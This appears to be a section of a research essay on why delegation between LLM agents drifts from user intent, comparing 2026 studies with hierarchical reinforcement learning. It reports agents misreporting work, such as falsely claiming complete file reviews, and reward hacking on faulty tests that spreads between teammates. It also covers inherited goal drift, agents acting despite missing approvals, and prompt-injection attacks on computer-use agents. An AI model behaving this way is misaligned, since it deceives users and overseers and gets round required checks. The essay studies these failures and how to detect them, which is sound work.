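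Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, three agents also wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts.

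Most of these agents reported to a user rather than to an orchestrator. The best evidence about delegation comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review collections of files containing planted defects, for example to look for security problems in a billing service. All the files would have fit into each main model's context window. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

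Across twelve models, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of reviews. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of review misleading. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read all 221 files and that this was "not a sample". It had never opened 46 of them, including the one with the defect it missed.

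They then ran six of the models another 1,200 times, forbidding subagents in half the runs and requiring them in the other half. The last row of this table follows from the two above it.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
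| Misleading, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

A user who asks for a review is less likely to get a misleading one if the agent delegates, because more of the reviews are complete. The fourth row therefore doesn't show that delegation makes agents less honest. With delegation, explicit false claims fell from 207 to 98, but reviews that didn't mention the gap rose from 69 to 85. One possible explanation is that orchestrators often didn't know which files their subagents had skipped, though the experiment didn't test that. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

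Neither the orchestrators nor the subagents were learning during these reviews, so if rewards caused the false reports, they did so in earlier training. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this might have happened, but tested neither. Graders may have given high marks to convincing reports without checking the work behind them. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The first explanation has some support, since OpenAI blamed false claims by its older model o3 on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI has since used impossible tasks in training and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

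If the first explanation is right, the HRL mechanism acted earlier, during the model's training. The model would have been trained on a measure that left out part of what the designers wanted, and it would bring the resulting habit to every job, even as a subagent with frozen weights.

Developers can catch many false reports by comparing them with records of the work. A detector that Yang and colleagues built to do this scored 93.06% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than a model they simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. The detector needs the full record, which an orchestrator usually doesn't receive. But ordinary software can extract some of the facts, such as which files a subagent opened, and the orchestrator could read those with little extra computation.

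*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) goes further with a game-playing agent for which only ordinary code can mark a goal as achieved, based on recorded events rather than the agent's own statement that it has finished. The agent never completed a level in 52 runs, so strict checking may keep the records accurate without making the agent good at the task.

### Does it help to tell subagents the purpose?

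A contractor who knew that the owner was worried about fire would probably test some sensors. A HIRO worker can't take in an explanation like this, but a language model can, so an orchestrator might avoid the problem just by adding a sentence about the purpose to each instruction.

Knowing the purpose of a subtask can matter a great deal. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on harmless requests in dangerous surroundings, such as an inbox with a phishing email. Attacks succeeded 27.9% of the time when the agent had the user's original instruction and 79.1% when it had a list of subtasks instead. The researchers also had the model infer the user's intention from the subtasks and gave the agent the result, but 86.1% of attacks then succeeded. An agent evidently can't be relied on to recover what the subtasks leave out, so the orchestrator has to pass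 it on.

That doesn't always happen, and a purpose can't help if it gets lost in delegation. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites an experiment on financial rules by Li and Wang, in which the loss of relevant policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% with an orchestrator and subagents. The model was fairly small, at 32 billion parameters, so this is probably a bad case.

Even if the purpose reaches the subagent, the subagent still has to work out what it implies. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. In one task, an online shop's payments keep timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries them. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Each of the 64 tasks has five requirements. The first instruction covers at most two, and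 the agent can discover the rest from the project.

The researchers told some agents to treat a partial instruction as complete and others to treat it as evidence of what the user needed. For the eight strongest models, the second prompt raised the share of requirements met at the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points. But the share of tasks these agents fully completed was still 53 to 67 points lower than for agents whose instructions listed every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, completed 10.9% of the tasks with the partial instruction and 64.1% with the full one.

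These agents worked for a simulated user rather than an orchestrator, but a subagent given a short instruction and a statement of purpose is in a similar position. More information wouldn't always have helped. In 21 of the 100 failures the researchers examined, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it.

Knowing the purpose doesn't guarantee an honest report. The agents that skipped files in the review experiment could see the user's request. Knowing the purpose also doesn't make an agent good at steering other agents. When Shen and colleagues tested their steering agent without training it first, it made the five-role system's results worse, even though it could see the overall goal.

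So it's worth telling subagents the purpose, but the orchestrator still needs a separate way to check the work. It may also help to distinguish the user's words from the orchestrator's guesses. If the instruction about *The Night We Met* had marked "song by Lord Huron" as a guess, the subagent would have had a reason to look for other works with that title. Banning all guesses would lose some useful ones. In the same experiments, an orchestrator correctly added the author's name to a question about the book *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book.

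## Causes of drift that manager–worker experiments could not show

The orchestrator that took *The Night We Met* for a song brought that belief from its earlier training. HIRO's manager couldn't make a mistake of this kind, because it starts training with no beliefs about the world at all. HRL researchers keep their experiments simple so that they can study learning, but an experiment can't reveal a cause of drift that its design rules out. The standard design has four features that matter here:

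- The worker starts with no aims or habits. A subagent arrives with whatever habits its earlier training gave it, and sometimes with another agent's history in its context.
- The goal arrives exactly as the manager sent it. Agents may reword a written instruction several times before anyone acts on it.
- The manager sees the state that results. An orchestrator often sees only a report, and subagents sometimes report work as complete when it isn't.
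- There are usually two levels, with one worker acting at a time. Language-model systems can have longer chains, and subagents that read one another's work.

Dayan and Hinton's maze is a partial exception because it had several levels of managers. But each manager chose a fresh command from the same short list, so no wording could be lost between levels.

### Habits and beliefs from elsewhere

An orchestrator's beliefs can distort how it interprets a report as well as what it asks for. In one of the runs that Stojanovska and colleagues examined, a subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator thought the book came out in 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong," although its instructions had described the subagent as a specialist in factual questions.

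Habits can also come from the text in an agent's context. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this with a simulated hedge fund. The agent trades stocks over a series of quarters, with a system prompt instructing it to maximise profit. Meanwhile it receives messages that push it towards a different goal, such as emails from stakeholders worried about the environment. The profitable stocks aren't the low-emission ones, so the agent can't satisfy both goals.

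The simulation comes from a 2025 technical report by Arike and colleagues, who found that several models drifted from their assigned goal. According to Menon and colleagues, Arike's group identified pattern-matching as the main cause, meaning that agents tended to keep doing what their context already showed. If so, a new agent might pick up the drift just by reading an old agent's history.

Menon and colleagues measure drift at time $t$ as

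$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. A fund with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. Zero means no drift and 1 means complete drift.

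Under pressure alone, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

The researchers then had each newer model spend 10 steps continuing a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash now generally made the drift worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering typically identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

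A model that takes over inherits the old agent's stocks as well as its history. A HIRO worker can also inherit a bad position, such as a robot stuck behind a block, but it has no record of its predecessor's choices to imitate. In the trading experiment, the effect of the inherited stocks is hard to separate from the effect of the history. In a variant with a planned change of goal, most models put new money into the right stocks but never sold the old ones, possibly because they hadn't understood that existing holdings counted. An experiment with the prompt supports this reading for GPT-5-mini, which recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly told it to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. But Qwen3-235B and Gemini were moving further from the goal after they took over, which inherited stocks can't explain.

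The effect was much weaker in a second simulation, in which agents ordered the queue in an emergency room. Their assigned goal was to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that the queue was an easier task with fewer possible actions.

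A model's general obedience to its system prompt poorly predicted its resistance to inherited drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was one of the models most easily influenced by the old history.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may resist better. The experiment still shows which kinds of delegation to worry about. A fork inherits any bad habits in the conversation it copies, and a new model that takes over a long job halfway through inherits any in the job's history. An ordinary subagent avoids this because it has no history to imitate.

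### Cheating that spreads between teammates

HIRO has one worker, so its experiments can't show how workers influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming agents. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on problems with a deliberately faulty test that every correct program failed. The agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to abort and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated, for example by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

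Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' submissions from the previous round. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" otherwise.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents told they were in a team but not given the sentence.

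In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These two groups may have differed in other ways, since some faulty tests are probably easier to cheat than others. Experiments with planted records avoid this problem because the researcher decides who sees what. This is how often agents cheated when the planted record contained different numbers of accepted cheats:

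| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

A teammate's cheat seems to have this effect both because it shows that the system permits cheating and because it shows how to cheat. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating sharply without showing anyone a method. In another experiment, single agents saw a working cheat with no label or author, and cheating rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

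Rejecting cheats was therefore only a partial defence. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated. None of the experiments removed rejected cheats from the record, and Vaid suggests testing whether doing so helps.

Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted. A warning in the record itself, above an honest agent's code, had almost no effect.

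Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round, and submissions were unlabelled. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating by one agent doesn't always spread.

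HRL research gives reason to expect agents to exploit a faulty test if they learned from a reward for passing it, but no reason to expect the habit to spread between agents whose weights never change. The rates in these experiments don't measure how common this is in ordinary work. No honest program could pass the tests, which made cheating unusually tempting, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

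How much agents see of one another's work also matters. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This resembles the trading experiment, where the new model received the full history. Subagents that see only their own assignment are protected from this influence, at least until the orchestrator shows them a teammate's solution or they start working in a shared repository.

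### What agents lose when they rewrite a message

The numbers in a HIRO goal reach the worker unchanged, but an instruction in English may change along the way, especially if one agent summarises it for another, which then summarises it again.

Repeated translation can badly distort a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated texts out of English and back 100 times. One news story was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. In the version produced after 100 rounds through Thai, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a large rock, which caused an explosion. The damage was much smaller with French, or with a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature close to zero, factual accuracy fell slightly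 over the first two rounds and then stayed stable.

These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and few orchestrators translate their instructions through Thai. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, ran a test much closer to delegation. Each message was a work briefing with twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. Six agents in turn received only the previous agent's message and had to pass on the whole briefing. Zeng checked how many of the facts a reader could recover.

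With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handoffs, whatever format the messages used. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, between 61.2% and 81.7% survived, depending on the format. The best format for both models was ordinary prose with an instruction to include every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, and with it the strong model preserved every fact.

The small model lost more facts when it first filled in a fixed form with six headings than when it wrote ordinary prose, but it lost fewer with the form in later handoffs. Between the first handoff and the sixth, it lost 21.8 percentage points with completely free prose and 4.7 with the fixed form. A form may help because each fact has a definite place, although the small model could also have been familiar with the format, JSON, which is common in programming.

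Zeng's agents only had to pass a message on. An orchestrator usually has to change it, by selecting, combining or applying the information. Zeng cites an experiment by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such collapses happen because the stages transform the content. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) supports the idea that transformation is risky. After 20 rounds of requested edits, even that study's frontier models, such as GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, had degraded documents by 25% on average. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models tested got through it without loss. (The test involved repeated edits rather than handoffs between agents.)

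### When a requirement becomes a remark

Counting the facts that survive each handoff can miss a more dangerous kind of loss, in which agents pass a fact on but stop treating it as a reason not to act. For example, suppose a company wants to send a summary to an outside vendor, and a reviewer finds that the required security approval is missing. The next agent writes that the approval is a formality that someone can complete later. The following agent reads this, acknowledges that the approval is missing, and sends the summary anyway.

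This example comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. Their main experiment had 1,296 runs, and in every one a reviewer had correctly identified a condition that blocked some action. A model then rewrote the finding as a handoff, and a separate agent chose what to do without seeing the full policy. When the handoff stated the condition directly, every condition stayed in force and no agent took a forbidden action. The researchers compared this with five ways of weakening it:

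| What happened in the handoff | Condition lost its force | Agent took a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| *Compression*: the finding went through several summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| *Ownership deferral*: the handoff left the approval for someone later to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| *Convergence*: repeated remarks described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| *Plan assimilation*: the condition became an adjustment to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
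| *Precedent substitution*: an earlier, similar approval took the place of the missing one | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Compression damaged the most handoffs, but ownership deferral led to about twice as many forbidden actions. A handoff that leaves approval to an unnamed person may give the next agent a reason to go ahead, whereas a summary that omits details may just be vague.

The table shows how harmful these changes can be, not how often they occur, because Sun and colleagues set up the conditions for each one, for example by putting a deadline before the blocked action. They also had a single model response simulate the whole series of summaries, so the 97.2% doesn't measure several agents working in turn.

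Damaged handoffs were easy to repair once the missing information was available. The researchers took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and added back four details: that the action must stop, what approval was missing, who could give it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the "stop" label also reduced them to zero. An orchestrator could therefore keep hard requirements in a separate field and have ordinary software copy them word for word from one agent to the next, though this wouldn't help with requirements that nobody had recognised as such.

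### The zone of indifference

The agent that sent the vendor summary knew that the approval was missing and could have objected, but it followed the handoff. Tomašev and colleagues describe this kind of compliance using the *zone of indifference*, a term from research on human organisations for the range of instructions that a person carries out without thinking critically about them. An employee may file a document without asking why but refuse to shred evidence. They argue that safety training and the system prompt set the limits of a language model's zone, and that the model complies with anything that doesn't clearly cross them.

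When agents accept a wide range of instructions without question, small errors can pass down a chain of delegation. If agent A slightly misstates the user's wishes to agent B, and B passes the misstatement to C, each instruction may look acceptable to the agent that receives it. No agent has a reason to refuse, even though the final action may be one the user would have forbidden. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a subagent may be reluctant to challenge an orchestrator because models tend to be agreeable and follow instructions.

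A HIRO worker never objects to its goals either, because its design gives it no way to question them. The experiments therefore can't show what would happen if it could.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should stop and ask when an instruction is permissible but suspiciously ambiguous. They don't test this, but an experiment by Sun and colleagues comes close. The agents' normal instructions were to treat the handoff as authoritative, which amounts to giving them a very wide zone. When the researchers kept the same 64 handoffs but told the agents to check for visible authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. Most of the models' compliance evidently came from how the prompt described their job. The handoffs were still damaged, though, so the next agent without such a prompt would have had the same problem.

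More objections aren't always better. The orchestrator that rejected the right date for *A Gathering of Shadows* was also questioning what another agent had told it. Questions also take time, and a system with a hundred subagents could send a person more of them than anyone could answer. Asking agents to check one specific thing, such as whether an approval exists, avoids most of these problems, but it requires the developer to know in advance what might go wrong.

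### How losses could add up along a chain

Suppose each handoff loses a small part of what the user wanted. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple formula for the total:

$$L = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share lost at each handoff, $k$ is the number of handoffs, and $L$ is the share lost by the end. If each handoff loses 3%, 97% survives the first and 97% of that survives the second. After five handoffs, $0.97^5 \approx 0.859$ remains, so $L$ is 14.1%. After ten, $L$ is 26.3%.

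Now suppose checks repair half of each loss as it happens. The effective loss per handoff is then 1.5%, and the total after ten handoffs is $1 - 0.985^{10}$, or about 14.0%. This is about the same as the total loss after five handoffs without checks.

These percentages illustrate a model and were not measured. Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual and list as an open question how such losses build up in real chains. Nobody has shown that 3% is a typical loss, and it isn't clear what losing 3% of an intention would mean. In the vendor example, one softened phrase reversed the decision even though nearly all the information survived.

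The formula also assumes that every handoff loses the same share. In Zeng's experiment with a strong model, nearly all the loss happened when an agent first put the briefing into a new format. One format lost about 2.7% of the facts at the first handoff and almost none after that. From that first loss, the formula would have predicted a loss of about 15% after six handoffs. A chain can also include one agent that loses much more than the others, such as a small model that a developer added to save money.

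The assumption that handoffs fail independently is also doubtful. Darapaneni and colleagues introduce $\varepsilon$ as the probability that a handoff fails to preserve the intent. If each of ten handoffs has a 3% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can range from 30%, if no two ever fail in the same run, down to 3%, if all ten always fail together, for instance because every agent misreads the same ambiguous word. Agents that run on the same model probably share many weaknesses, which tends to make their failures coincide.

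Errors can also accumulate when they all point the same way. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that when models repeatedly paraphrased medical texts, the claims became steadily more certain. Small random errors might partly cancel out, but repeated shifts toward certainty can turn a possible side effect into a definite one.

Finally, the formula without checks allows no recovery, but real agents sometimes correct what they receive. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had chains of three agents judge whether voters should recall particular Taiwanese politicians in 2025. All three agents had the same background material. The first also saw ten slanted social media comments, which moved its judgement by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to +1. The second received the first agent's judgement and reasons but not the comments, and its judgement moved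 by 0.105. The third agent's judgement moved by 0.078, so 54% of the original shift had disappeared. The later agents weighed what they received against their own evidence, although no one had told them to look for manipulation.

Agents seem to need evidence beyond the message they receive to catch an error in it. Zeng inserted a wrong name into some of the briefings, and it survived three more handoffs in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The agents had no other source, so they could not know the name was wrong. Extra agents may therefore act as checks if they can consult the original request or the underlying documents, but an agent that sees only the previous message can at best copy it accurately.

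An orchestrator with a hundred parallel subagents gives a hundred assignments, but each assignment goes through only one handoff. The chain of handoffs gets longer when subagents create their own subagents, or when a long job passes from one agent to the next. Developers can shorten it by giving every agent the user's original words along with the latest instruction.

### Classifications of failure

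A classification of failures gives a rough idea of how many of these problems HRL research could have predicted. The best-known one for language-model agents comes from Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). As Stojanovska and colleagues summarise it, it covers failures of specification, coordination and verification. Zeng cites it for the finding that misalignment between agents, rather than the ability of the underlying model, accounts for more than a third of failures. Here is how the three areas compare with the results from HRL:

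| Area | What HRL could have predicted | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Goals that are wrong or out of reach, and measures that leave out part of the purpose | Ambiguous wording, and wrong guesses based on the orchestrator's earlier training |
| Coordination | One level leaving the work to the other, and orders that no longer suit a changed worker | Agents copying a teammate's cheat or an earlier agent's habits |
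| Verification | A manager learning the wrong lesson because nobody checked whether the worker obeyed | False reports, and rejected work that still teaches other agents how to cheat |

Researchers could have used HRL to predict something in every area, mostly about what happens when agents learn from a reward. Most of the failures they could not have predicted this way involve what agents already know, what they read, or what they write.

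Sun and colleagues studied five kinds of loss, a newer classification that covers only handoffs. One of them, compression, has a rough counterpart in HRL, because a learned goal space can leave out information that the worker needs. The other four have no counterpart, because a goal vector can't express things like an appeal to precedent or a claim that a requirement is a formality.

Both classifications describe failures more clearly than they explain them. The mistake about *The Night We Met* was a specification failure, a coordination failure and a verification failure. The specification was bad, the subagent never learned that the user might have meant a book, and nobody compared the answer with the original question. To find out which to fix, a developer would have to change one at a time and rerun the task, much as Sun and colleagues did when they replayed the same 64 handoffs with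 different repairs.
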